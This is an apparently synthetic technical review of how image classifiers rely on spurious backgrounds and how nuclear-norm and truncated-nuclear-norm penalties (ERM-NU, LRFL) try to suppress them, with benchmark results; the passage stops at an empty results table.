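# Suppressing spurious background features in learned vision representations

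## Background features and how reliance on them is measured

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "waterbird", to a picture. It learns from labelled examples, in which the background often predicts the label. Most photographs of ducks also show water, for instance, so a classifier can score well by recognising water and then fail on a duck in a field. Water is a spurious feature in this case, a property that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Several families of methods try to weaken or remove such features inside a trained model. Judging these methods requires finding out where a model represents the background and whether the background affects the label it assigns.

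The first and larger part of an image classification network, the backbone, turns an image's pixels into a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called the image's representation or features. The second part, the head, is usually a linear classifier, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these numbers. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network's weights to make the average loss on the training data small. If a photograph shows a gull standing in a forest, this objective does not distinguish the gull from the forest.

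Object and background information also don't stay in separate places inside the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier on pairs of images with and without a visual cue. At successive layers, they replaced the features at the cue's original location with those from the cue-free image. In early layers, this undid the cue's effect on the classifier's answer. When the cue was the background of a bird picture, the replacement typically stopped working about 61% of the way through a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. By then, the background's influence had spread beyond its original location. Much of the work on final features therefore studies directions, which are unit vectors in feature space along which some property of images varies.

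### Encoding, use and harm

When an image shows a gull in front of a forest, a model's features may encode the forest, its classification head may use that information, and using it may cause a mistake. These three possibilities are easy to confuse.

Features encode the background if it can be recovered from them. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on frozen features. A simpler method needs only paired images. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) pasted 64 birds onto both land and water. They subtracted the average land features from the average water features and scaled the result to length one to get the background direction v.

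Whether a classifier uses the background depends on its head. A linear head with weights w gives features z a score, and a positive score means "waterbird". The background direction v contributes ⟨w, v⟩⟨z, v⟩ to that score, where ⟨·, ·⟩ is the inner product. If the background varies only along v, the head ignores it exactly when ⟨w, v⟩ = 0.

Using the background doesn't always harm a classifier's predictions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a positive score means waterbird, the gull's shape adds 2, a water scene adds 3 and a land scene subtracts 3. The gull scores 5 on water but −1 in the forest, so the classifier calls the forest gull a landbird. Halving the head's weight along v raises the forest score to 0.5, which corrects the prediction even though the head still uses the background. With a weight of zero, the gull scores 2 in either scene, but a probe can still detect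 the forest from the features as easily as before.

Real models show both separations. Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2, a large pretrained vision backbone, on birds whose class always matched their scene. Penalties on the head's sensitivity to v raised accuracy on the bird and scene combination with the lowest accuracy from 51.6% to 93% or more. Under some of those penalties, the original direction still detected the background almost perfectly. A model can also use the background without visible harm. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that an ordinary classifier trained on UrbanCars, a test described below, reached 98.5% accuracy when test images followed the training correlations, but swapping only the background changed its predicted class in 22.9% of cases.

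That flip rate is a fairly direct measure of how much a model uses the background, but it is coarse, because a background can change a score substantially without reversing the decision. Wang and Lu therefore record how much the predicted class's score drops when they remove the cue. Accuracy under a changed scene measures the harm from relying on the background, but not whether a successful remedy altered the features or only the head. Determining that requires probes and retrained heads.

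### Scenes, companions and camera traces

In this literature, "background" can mean the scene, a co-occurring object or an acquisition artefact. The scene is the setting, such as a forest or a lake. A co-occurring object is one that tends to appear beside the target, such as a fire hydrant next to a city car. Acquisition artefacts are traces of how someone made or collected the image. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) cite hospital tags on chest radiographs and report another example in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. ImageNet is a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, and most vision models of the past decade were trained or tested on it. When Li and colleagues laid a similar watermark over every test image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

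Random sensor noise that appears equally often with every label does not help a classifier predict the label, so it is not a spurious feature. It can still obscure useful features, and a method that removes it may improve accuracy without changing how much the model relies on background scenes.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the most widely used test in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of bamboo and broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on its matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, because waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the set and only 5% of them appear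 on land.

The test set has 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds. Researchers report accuracy for each of the four combinations of class and background, and single out the lowest as the worst-group accuracy. They also report an average, which Sagawa and colleagues weight by each combination's share of the training set. A classifier that used only the background would have a weighted average of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

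Their ordinarily trained ResNet-50 averaged 97.3% accuracy but reached only 60.0% on its worst group, even though it had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) suggest in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that a network with spare capacity can use the background for most images and memorise the few that do not fit. They reproduced the pattern in simulated data with 100 informative but noisy coordinates and 100 much cleaner spurious ones. When they replaced the spurious coordinates with uninformative noise, larger models no longer did worse on the rare groups. A simulation is the best case for suppression because the experimenter knows which coordinates to remove.

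Ordinary training does not always give 60.0%. The same network scored 6.7% on its worst group when training stopped after one pass through the data, and Wang and Lu report 75.8%, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. A method's gain is therefore meaningful only when compared with a baseline trained in the same way. Factors other than background also affect the score. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels and reports that worst-group accuracy fell for most existing methods when the mix of species within the rare group shifted.

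A harder version of Waterbirds removes the exceptions. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, call the two versions Waterbirds-95% and Waterbirds-100%. In Waterbirds-100%, every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land, so the labels fit the bird type and the scene equally well. When Petryk and colleagues kept the training images and relabelled the test images by scene, an ordinary ResNet-50 named the scene correctly 86.75% of the time, averaged over the four groups. Methods that give extra weight to the exceptions can't help here because there are none, so any success must come from information outside the labels.

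In controlled tests with a smaller network, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that reliance on background shortcuts grew as the background became more strongly correlated with the label in the training data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports, from experiments with altered backgrounds, that reliance also depends on a feature's availability, or how easily a network can extract it, and that this holds for models pretrained on ImageNet too.

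### UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted shortcuts rather than the one in Waterbirds. Each image shows a car in the centre, a scene behind it and an object to its right. The task is to tell urban body types, such as sedans, from country ones, such as trucks. In training, the scene (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a stop sign or a cow) each match the car type in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images and neither in 0.25%. The paper's supplement gives 4,000 training images per class, so neither cue matches in about ten images per class.

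Li and colleagues measure reliance on each shortcut by how far accuracy falls below its level on the training mix. A car classifier trained in the ordinary way reached 97.6% on that mix. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was unusual, by 11.2 when only the co-occurring object was, and by 69.2 when both were. The last figure is far more than the sum of the other two. When only one shortcut is misleading, the other still helps the model answer correctly, so a test that changes only the background can make the model seem to rely on the car more than it does.

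Reducing a model's reliance on one cue can also increase its reliance on the other. Li and colleagues tried group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the group where it is highest, using group labels only for the scene. The drop in accuracy on unusual scenes shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the drop on unusual objects grew from 11.3 to 26.9. Anyone who measured only the effect of unusual scenes would have concluded that the method worked.

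### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Both of those tests plant a correlation. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, set out to measure the ones that natural photographs already contain. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training and 450 test images in each, and called the result ImageNet-9. Software then cut out the foreground objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the Mixed-Same images the new background comes from another picture of the same class. In the Mixed-Rand images it comes from a class chosen at random and carries no information about the label. The measure is a subtraction:

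background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

The background gap is a model's accuracy on Mixed-Same minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Mixed-Same serves as the control because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old scene in both sets of images. The original photographs lack these defects, so comparing Mixed-Rand with them would be misleading. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Its background gap is therefore 6.0 points, compared with the 19.9-point difference between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand.

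For the 2020 networks, the gap was 6 to 14 points when they were trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points when they were trained only on the pictures in the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer class labels or more data explained this difference and found that neither explained much of it. Networks trained only on backgrounds classified the original photographs correctly 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The more accurate networks got more information from backgrounds and were also less affected by wrong ones.

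For 87.5% of foregrounds, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. This is a worst case, because they searched for such backgrounds. The average effect, measured by the gap, is much smaller. They also estimated that a classifier needed the background for about 35% of images, by counting the images it classified correctly in the original but incorrectly on a random background. That count has no Mixed-Same control, so part of it probably reflects damage from cutting out the foregrounds.

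### Singular values and measures of rank

All these tests look at answers. Many of the methods for suppressing backgrounds work instead on the feature matrix, in which each row holds the features of one image, and they describe it by its singular values. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix Z as a sum of simple pieces:

Z = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in feature space, at right angles to the others. The matching u lists the images' relative positions along it, and the singular value σ gives the direction's strength. Here is a made-up feature matrix for four images and three features:

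| Image | Scene | Bird | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Landbird on water | 5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Waterbird on land | −5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Landbird on land | −5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The columns are at right angles, so the singular values are simply their lengths: 10, 3 and 1. Four common measures summarise them.

- The rank is the number of singular values above zero, here 3.
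- The nuclear norm is their sum, 14. Shrinking the noise from 1 to 0.001 leaves the rank at 3 but lowers the nuclear norm to about 13. Because it responds gradually, and is convex, optimisers can use it as a stand-in for rank.
- The stable rank is the sum of the squares divided by the largest square: (100 + 9 + 1) / 100 = 1.10. Nearly all the squared strength lies along one direction.
- The effective rank is the entropy of the singular values after dividing each by their sum. The shares are 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07 and the entropy is 0.76. Many authors quote its exponential instead, here 2.14, which would be 3 if all three values were equal.

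Doubling every feature doubles the nuclear norm but leaves the other three measures unchanged. The nuclear norm can therefore fall just because the features have become smaller.

None of the four depends on what a direction represents. The strongest direction in the table is the scene, but swapping the headings "Scene" and "Bird" would not change any of the numbers. Unlike the single column here, real sensor noise tends to spread thinly over many weak directions, whereas a type of scene that thousands of images share can form a strong one.

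Correlation in the training data also makes scene and bird harder to separate. The first and last rows alone form a small version of Waterbirds-100%, in which the scene and bird columns are proportional. The decomposition then merges them into one direction, with a weight of 0.96 on the scene and 0.29 on the bird. In a large set with equal classes and a 95% match, the leading direction is almost the same. The direction that still separates bird from scene has a typical size of 0.63 per image, compared with 0.5 for the noise.

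## Penalising the nuclear norm of the features

The nuclear norm does not depend on what each feature direction represents, so penalising it can suppress backgrounds selectively only if something else preserves the object features. *Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Shi, Ming and colleagues, 2023; published at a conference in 2024) introduced ERM-NU, which uses the ordinary classification loss for this. The method fine-tunes a pretrained network to classify objects correctly while keeping the nuclear norm of its features small. It needs no background labels or edited images.

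### From rank to a trainable penalty

Shi and colleagues designed ERM-NU for domain generalisation, in which a model trains on several kinds of images, called domains, and must then classify a new kind. They assume that two sets of hidden features generate each image. Invariant features, such as the window pattern of a house, depend only on the class. Environmental features, such as the background or the drawing style, depend on both the class and the domain, so they can correlate with a label in the training images but not elsewhere. Their main hypothesis is that environmental features correlate less with the label than invariant features do.

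If that is true, a network with room for only a few directions should fill them with object features, because those lower the classification loss the most. This suggests the objective

minimise: classification loss + λ · rank(Φ(X))

where X is a batch of images, Φ(X) is the matrix of their features and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rank changes only in whole steps, so its gradient gives training no guidance. Shi and colleagues therefore replace it with its convex stand-in, the nuclear norm, written ‖·‖∗:

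minimise: classification loss + λ · ‖Φ(X)‖∗

For matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1, the nuclear norm is the tightest convex function that never exceeds the rank. For other matrices, the nuclear norm and the rank can differ greatly.

In code, the method adds very little to ordinary training:

```
features = backbone(images)
loss = cross_entropy(head(features), labels)
loss = loss + lam * svdvals(features).sum()
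```

The last line computes the singular values of the batch's features and adds λ times their sum to the loss. The penalty's gradient passes back through the whole backbone, so it can change the representation as well as the head. The trained network runs as fast as it would without the penalty.

### What shrinkage does to 10, 3 and 1

Cai, Candès and Shen (2008), in *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion*, worked out what a nuclear-norm penalty does when its only opponent is the squared distance to a given matrix Y. The matrix X that minimises

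½‖X − Y‖² + τ‖X‖∗

keeps the directions of Y and replaces each singular value σ with σ − τ, or with zero if σ is smaller than τ. The made-up matrix of four bird pictures had singular values of 10 for the scene, 3 for the bird and 1 for noise. A threshold τ of 2 changes them as follows.

| Direction | Before | After | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 10 | 8 | 20% |
| Bird | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| Noise | 1 | 0 | 100% |

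Each direction shrinks by the same amount, or to zero if it is weaker than that, so weak directions lose a larger share of their strength. The noise disappears and the rank falls from 3 to 2, but the scene is now eight times as strong as the bird. A threshold of 3 would remove the bird and leave the scene at 7.

ERM-NU replaces the squared distance with the classification loss, which rises when features that help predict the label shrink. The penalty pulls every nonzero singular value down with the same force, λ, regardless of its size. A direction therefore settles at the strength where weakening it further would raise the classification loss as fast as it lowers the penalty. Weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, exerts less force as a weight approaches zero, so it tends to leave many small weights in place. Shi and colleagues build their theory on this difference.

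### The theorem

Their model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and d hidden features, of which r describe the object and the rest the background. Multiplying each feature by y gives a number z, which is positive when the feature supports the correct class. For an object feature, z is uniform between 0 and 1, so the feature always supports the correct class and the average of z is ½. For a background feature in training, z falls between 0 and 1 with probability ½ + γ and between −1 and 0 with probability ½ − γ, so its average is γ. In the shifted test data, these probabilities swap and the average becomes −γ. The features are independent of one another within each class, and γ lies between 3/√r and ½.

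The network multiplies feature j by an adjustable weight wⱼ, and a fixed head adds up the results. Shi and colleagues compare two ways of training these weights.

- **Weight decay.** Training adds (λ/2)Σwⱼ² to the loss. Lemma 1 shows that every object feature then receives the same weight α and every background feature the same weight β, with 0 < β < α < 1/√r and α/β < 3/(4γ). Squared weights make it cheaper to use many features a little than a few features a lot, so the best solution uses everything that correlates with the label.
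- **A rank limit.** At most B of the weights may differ from zero, where B is no larger than r. Lemma 2 shows that the best solution uses exactly B features and that all of them describe the object. If a background feature had a nonzero weight, some object feature would have a weight of zero, and moving the weight across would lower the loss.

Strictly, the rank-limited problem has no best solution, because increasing the weights on the object features always reduces the loss further. Capping the total size of the weights fixes this, and the exchange argument still holds.

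Proposition 3 combines the lemmas. If d exceeds r/γ² + r, the rank-limited solution classifies every shifted test image correctly, while the weight-decay solution's accuracy is at most e^(−r/10). For example, if r = 400 and γ = 0.3 (meaning a background feature supports the correct class in 80% of training images), d must exceed 400/0.09 + 400, or about 4,844. This requires more than eleven background features for each object feature. The weight-decay solution's accuracy is then at most e^(−40), which is practically zero. The proposition also requires λ to exceed √r/e^(√r/5), about 0.37 here, times an unspecified constant.

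With weight decay, the classifier chooses the wrong class almost every time on shifted data. The 400 object features add up to about 200 there, and the 4,445 background features to about −1,330. An object feature has less than 2.5 times the weight of a background feature, so if each background feature has weight 1, the object contributes less than 500 and the background about −1,330.

This outcome requires every background feature to reverse its correlation at once. If the test backgrounds were merely uninformative, as in the Mixed-Rand images of ImageNet-9, the background total would average near zero, with a standard deviation of about 39. The object's contribution of 200 would then be enough to classify nearly every case correctly, even under weight decay.

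The proof depends on the assumption that γ < ½, meaning that the background correlates less with the label than the object does. At γ = ½, background and object features look the same in training, so neither method can separate them. Shi and colleagues also give all features the same range of values, so their model leaves out backgrounds that correlate less with the label but have larger feature values. They acknowledge that independent, uniformly distributed features are a strong assumption and that the analysis does not fully explain networks trained on real images. The proof also concerns a limit on rank, whereas ERM-NU penalises the nuclear norm.

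The fixed head also matters. In *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, Scarvelis and Solomon treat a network as two successive parts. They prove that penalising the nuclear norm of the network's Jacobian, the matrix describing how sensitive its outputs are to its inputs, is equivalent to penalising the squared sizes of the two parts' Jacobians. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives the replacement penalty as half the sum of the two squared sizes.

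A similar equivalence changes the result for weight decay in the model of Shi and colleagues. Suppose training can also adjust the head's weights aⱼ and weight decay applies to both layers. Feature j then acts through the product p = aⱼwⱼ, and the smallest possible value of ½(aⱼ² + wⱼ²) is |p|. Weight decay therefore acts as a penalty on |p|, which can set a product to exactly zero. In the numerical case above, raising a feature's product from zero lowers the loss at a rate proportional to ½ for an object feature and 0.3 for a background feature. Over a wide range of λ, the best solution keeps the object features and drops every background feature. The theorem thus shows that a rank limit outperforms weight decay on a single layer, which is a weaker baseline than weight decay throughout a network.

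### When one direction holds both object and background

The model gives each hidden feature its own adjustable weight. A real backbone doesn't, and a single direction in its features can encode both object and background. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), a theory of domain generalisation that uses style features instead of discarding them, allows for a related kind of mixing. Even when its assumptions identify the style features up to order and scale, the extracted representation may still contain traces of the features that determine the label ("causal leakage").

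Low rank does not undo such mixing. With two classes, one direction is enough for any linear classifier, including one that relies heavily on the background. Let F be the feature matrix, a the head's weights and s = Fa the list of scores. Then

‖F‖∗ ≥ ‖s‖ / ‖a‖

and a matrix F of rank one can reach this minimum. The minimum depends on the size of the scores and not on whether they come from the bird, the water or a blend of the two. It also falls as the head's weights grow. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging the head, without changing any prediction.

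In Shi and colleagues' toy experiment, each input consists of one number for the object and one for the background. The feature extractor is a free 2×2 matrix, so it can mix the two numbers in this way. The sign of the background number matches the label 70% of the time in training and 30% of the time in the shifted test data. Ordinary training reached 0.76 accuracy on the shifted data, and ERM-NU reached 0.94.

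If the decision boundary is a straight line through the origin, these accuracies imply that the classifier's weight on the background was about 69% of its weight on the object after ordinary training and about 17% after ERM-NU.

The improvement also does not require removing a direction. A strong penalty on the size of the scores alone would favour a background weight of about 11% of the object's, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.96. The object number already predicts most of what the background could add, so a classifier restricted to small scores gains little from using both. The toy result is good evidence that the penalty can reduce reliance on a weaker cue, but it only weakly supports the claim that the penalty does so by selecting features through rank.

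### Small batches

The rank objective assumes that a batch has more images than features. In their experiments on photographs, Shi and colleagues penalised the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, with a default batch size of 32. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023), which used the same testbed, reports that this batch size applies to each training domain. With three training domains, a batch holds about 96 images, so the rank of its feature matrix cannot exceed 96, whatever the network has learned.

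In such a batch, the penalty depends mostly on how similar the images' features are. The nuclear norm of 96 feature vectors of length 1 is 96 if they are all perpendicular to one another and √96, or about 9.8, if they are identical. The penalty therefore pulls the features in a batch together, while the classification loss keeps the classes apart. This could help a network ignore the scene when a batch contains the same animal in several places. Batches from DomainNet have fewer such repeats because the dataset has 345 classes. Its five training domains give 160 images per batch, and if all classes were equally common, most of those images would be the only one of their class.

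The same backbone produces every batch, so a direction that the penalty weakens in one batch tends to be weaker in the next. The method therefore still makes sense with small batches, but the penalty in the experiments then doesn't correspond directly to the rank in the theorem.

### Results on DomainBed

Shi and colleagues tested ERM-NU on DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built this testbed for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) because researchers had been comparing methods under inconsistent conditions. Each test trains a model on all domains but one and measures its accuracy on the one left out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks with nine algorithms and found that carefully tuned ERM did as well as the more elaborate methods, so gains of one or two points on DomainBed attracted attention.

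The ERM-NU experiments used five of its datasets and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. For each method, Shi and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on held-back images from the training domains, and averaged the results over three runs. They also combined the penalty with SWAD, a method that averages a network's weights over many training steps. The table gives percentage accuracy on the held-out domains.

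| Dataset | What differs between domains | ERM | ERM-NU | SWAD | SWAD-NU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.5 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| PACS | Photo, art, cartoon or sketch | 85.5 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 88.5 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product or everyday photo | 66.5 | 68.1 | 70.6 | 71.3 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 46.1 | 49.6 | 50.0 | 52.2 |
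| DomainNet | Six media, from quick drawings to photos | 40.9 | 43.4 | 46.5 | 47.1 |
| Average | | 63.3 | 65.0 | 66.9 | 67.8 |

Terra Incognita comes closest to a test of background suppression, because a new camera location brings a new background. It also shows the largest gain. Accuracy rose at all four locations, although the standard error for ordinary training reached 4.4 points at one of them. On PACS, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.4% on art but fell slightly on the other three domains.

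The size of these gains depends on the ERM baseline. Shi and colleagues took their ERM numbers from earlier published results instead of retraining ERM themselves. Teterwak and colleagues report ERM at 47.8% on Terra Incognita, 44.0% on DomainNet and 64.2% on average. Against those figures, ERM-NU's gain on Terra Incognita shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.8, its average gain falls to 0.8 and its advantage on DomainNet disappears. MIRO, a penalty that keeps the fine-tuned features close to the pretrained ones, did slightly better than the nuclear norm when each was combined with SWAD, averaging 68.1%.

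DomainBed accuracy is also an indirect measure of reliance on backgrounds. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Coloured MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably carries no information about how images map to labels. In Coloured MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, the relation between colour and label changes between domains, which makes it the suite's most direct test of a spurious feature. *Domain Generalization with Nuclear Norm Regularization*, an earlier workshop poster by Shi, Ming and colleagues, lists Coloured MNIST among its datasets, but the later paper reports no result for it, and no background swap or probe for the scene. The gains could come from weaker background features or from less overfitting to the training domains in general.

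### Choosing the strength

The default λ was 0.01, and the random search covered values from about 0.003 to 0.03. Shi and colleagues also varied λ and measured accuracy and the stable rank of the features on the held-out domain. As λ grew, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while stable rank fell. Because stable rank ignores overall scale, the penalty must have done more than scale down all the features.

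They attribute the rise to the loss of environmental features and the fall to the loss of invariant ones. This explanation fits the curve, but neither quantity shows which directions disappeared. Practitioners also cannot find the peak this way, because they do not have the new domain's labels during training.

Zhong, Pan and Lei (2024) tested the penalty independently in *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features*, using a different training schedule, and found it much more sensitive to λ.

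| Dataset | ERM | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 70.4 | 71.5 | 72.2 |
| PACS | 85.2 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.9 | 34.6 | 48.6 |
| VLCS | 78.6 | 47.3 | 80.0 |

At λ = 0.1, outside Shi and colleagues' search range, the penalty slightly beat ERM on all four datasets. At their default of 0.01, it did far worse than ERM on two. Too much rank reduction cannot explain those failures, since a penalty ten times stronger avoided them. On VLCS, accuracy collapsed on two held-out domains (to 13.9% on one) but exceeded ERM's on the other two. This looks more like unstable training than a gradual loss of useful directions. Zhong and colleagues call the need to tune λ a "fundamental limitation", because retraining on a large dataset for each candidate value is often impractical.

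A value of λ also transfers poorly between set-ups. The classification loss is averaged over images, but the nuclear norm grows with the batch size. If the features' directions and per-image strengths stay the same, doubling the number of images multiplies the nuclear norm by √2. At the same λ, the penalty is also stronger for networks whose features have a larger scale.

### Later baselines

Better ordinary training has since produced higher averages than ERM-NU. In ERM++, Teterwak and colleagues tuned parts of the procedure that earlier comparisons had left fixed. They started from stronger pretrained weights, trained until validation accuracy stopped improving, retrained on all the available data and averaged the weights during training. A ResNet-50 trained this way, without a rank penalty, averaged 68.9% on the same five datasets, compared with 65.0% for ERM-NU and 67.8% for SWAD-NU.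 A larger pretrained backbone raised the ERM++ average to 78.6%.

None of those changes targets backgrounds specifically, so an improvement as large as ERM-NU's on DomainBed is not in itself evidence of background suppression. SWAD-NU still outperforms the ResNet-50 version of ERM++ on Terra Incognita (52.2% to 51.2%) and VLCS (79.8% to 78.0%). These are the two datasets made up entirely of photographs, so their domains differ in scene but not in medium. However, the two methods start from different pretrained weights and train for different lengths of time, so these small leads cannot be credited to the nuclear norm.

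## Keeping only the leading singular directions

A penalty on the full nuclear norm also weakens the directions that a classifier needs, so a truncated nuclear norm leaves the strongest ones unpenalized. In *Learning Low-Rank Feature for Thorax Disease Classification*, Wang, Goel and colleagues (2024) use it to train classifiers of chest X-rays, where signs of disease are often faint and small. They call the method Low-Rank Feature Learning (LRFL) and expect it to discard image noise and most information from outside the diseased area.

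### The truncated nuclear norm

For a feature matrix F with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, the truncated nuclear norm is

‖F‖_T = σ_{T+1} + σ_{T+2} + … + σ_d

With T = 0, the penalty is the ordinary nuclear norm. The made-up bird matrix has singular values of 10, 3 and 1. Setting T = 1 leaves out the 10, so the penalty is 3 + 1 = 4. With T = 2, it is 1.

If only the squared distance to the original matrix opposes the penalty, as before, the best solution keeps the first T singular values and shrinks the rest. A threshold of 2 gives these results:

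| Direction | Before | Full nuclear norm | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Bird | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Noise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting T = 2 removes the noise without weakening the bird, which is the purpose of LRFL. Setting T = 1 suppresses the scene less than the full nuclear norm does, leaving it ten times as strong as the bird instead of eight. No choice of T removes the scene and keeps the bird, because the strongest directions are always kept first and the scene is stronger than the bird.

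### Where the label information lies

LRFL therefore depends on the leading directions containing what the classifier needs. Wang and colleagues tested this on three public X-ray collections: NIH ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and COVIDx. For each disease, they wrote the training labels as a column y of zeros and ones, with one entry per image. Each left singular vector u of the feature matrix also has one entry per image, so

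(uᵀy)² / ‖y‖²

is the share of the label that lies along that direction. They averaged these shares over the diseases and combined them over the leading directions. For ViT-B, a vision transformer with 768 features, the first 38 directions held about 0.96 of the label information on all three collections. (The paper's formula takes the square root of the summed squares of the shares. On COVIDx, where each training image has one of four labels, that quantity cannot exceed 0.5, so the reported 0.964 is presumably a plain sum.)

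This is good evidence that a classifier can work with about 5% of the directions, but it does not show what else those directions encode. In the bird matrix, a label of +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds lies entirely along the second direction, so the smallest T that keeps the label is 2, which also keeps the scene.

X-ray noise is a more promising target because much of it comes from random variation in the number of photons that reach the detector and, like other sensor noise, probably lies in the weak directions. But hospitals take chest X-rays in a standard way, so the images share much of their anatomical background, which adds nearly the same vector to every row of F. LRFL does not subtract the average row before the decomposition, so this shared background tends to produce a strong leading direction, which the penalty does not apply to.

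### The generalisation bound

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for shrinking the weak directions. Their theorem concerns a linear classifier that gradient descent trains on fixed features with a squared-error loss. With probability at least 1 − e^(−x), its expected error on a new image after t steps is at most

c₁‖Y − Ȳ‖² + c₁(1 − sλ)^(2t)‖Y‖² + c₂(T/n + ‖F‖_T/n) + c₃x/n

Here Y holds the labels of the n training images, and Ȳ is the part of Y that a linear combination of the features can reproduce. The step size is s, λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of FFᵀ/n, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. The bound adds up the label information missing from the features, the training error that gradient descent has not yet removed, a complexity term and a confidence term. The truncated nuclear norm appears in the complexity term, so lowering it reduces that term.

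Shrinking the weak directions can also loosen another part of the bound, because it reduces λ and the remaining training error then falls more slowly. The first two terms add up errors over the whole training set, but the bound is on the error for one image. The bound therefore supports keeping the tail of singular values small, but it is unlikely to be a useful numerical guarantee.

The theorem also applies only to new images from the same distribution as the training images. If a mark on the film predicts disease throughout that distribution, using the mark lowers a classifier's expected error, and the theorem gives no reason to remove it.

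### Reusing old singular vectors

The singular values of F depend on every training image, but ordinary gradient descent processes one batch at a time. ERM-NU computes its penalty on each batch separately, whereas LRFL approximates the norm for the whole training set.

Since F = UΣVᵀ, the singular values are the diagonal entries of UᵀFV. LRFL replaces U and V with copies Ũ and Ṽ from an earlier epoch, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. This gives

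‖F‖_T ≈ Σᵢ Σ_{s>T} Ũᵢₛ⟨fᵢ, ṽₛ⟩

where fᵢ is the feature vector of image i and ṽₛ is column s of Ṽ. Each image now contributes a separate term that depends only on its own features, so a batch can supply its share of the penalty. In the bird matrix with T = 1, the waterbird on water has a bird value of 1.5 and a noise value of 0.5, and its entry in both left singular vectors is 0.5. It contributes 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The other three images also contribute 1 each, which gives the correct total of 4.

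After a fixed number of epochs, the algorithm recomputes the features of all training images and updates Ũ and Ṽ. These updates matter because the approximation is linear and can fall below zero. If training reversed the sign of every bird value, the true singular value would still be 3, but the approximation based on the old vectors would be −3, which would reward the change. On ChestX-ray14, the method raised ViT-B's training time from 72 to 113 minutes on four graphics processors.

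### Whether LRFL changes the backbone

Wang and colleagues pretrain a network to reconstruct hidden parts of images, fine-tune it on the disease labels for 75 epochs, and then train it with the low-rank penalty for another 75. They write in their overview that they freeze the backbone in the last stage and train only the linear head, but their algorithm updates the weights of the whole network.

The form of the penalty supports the algorithm's version. The penalty depends on the features but not on the head's weights, so with a frozen backbone it would be constant, its gradient would be zero, and the last stage would amount to ordinary retraining of the head. The experiments also show that the features changed, since a measure of their complexity closely related to the third term of the bound fell from 0.0101 to 0.0076 on ChestX-ray14. LRFL as tested therefore almost certainly alters the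 representation, although the theorem covers only a head on fixed features.

### Results on chest X-rays

For ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, Wang and colleagues report the mean area under the curve (AUC). The AUC for one disease is the probability that the classifier scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it. All figures are percentages. ViT-S is a smaller vision transformer.

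| Dataset | Measure | ViT-S | ViT-S with LRFL | ViT-B | ViT-B with LRFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
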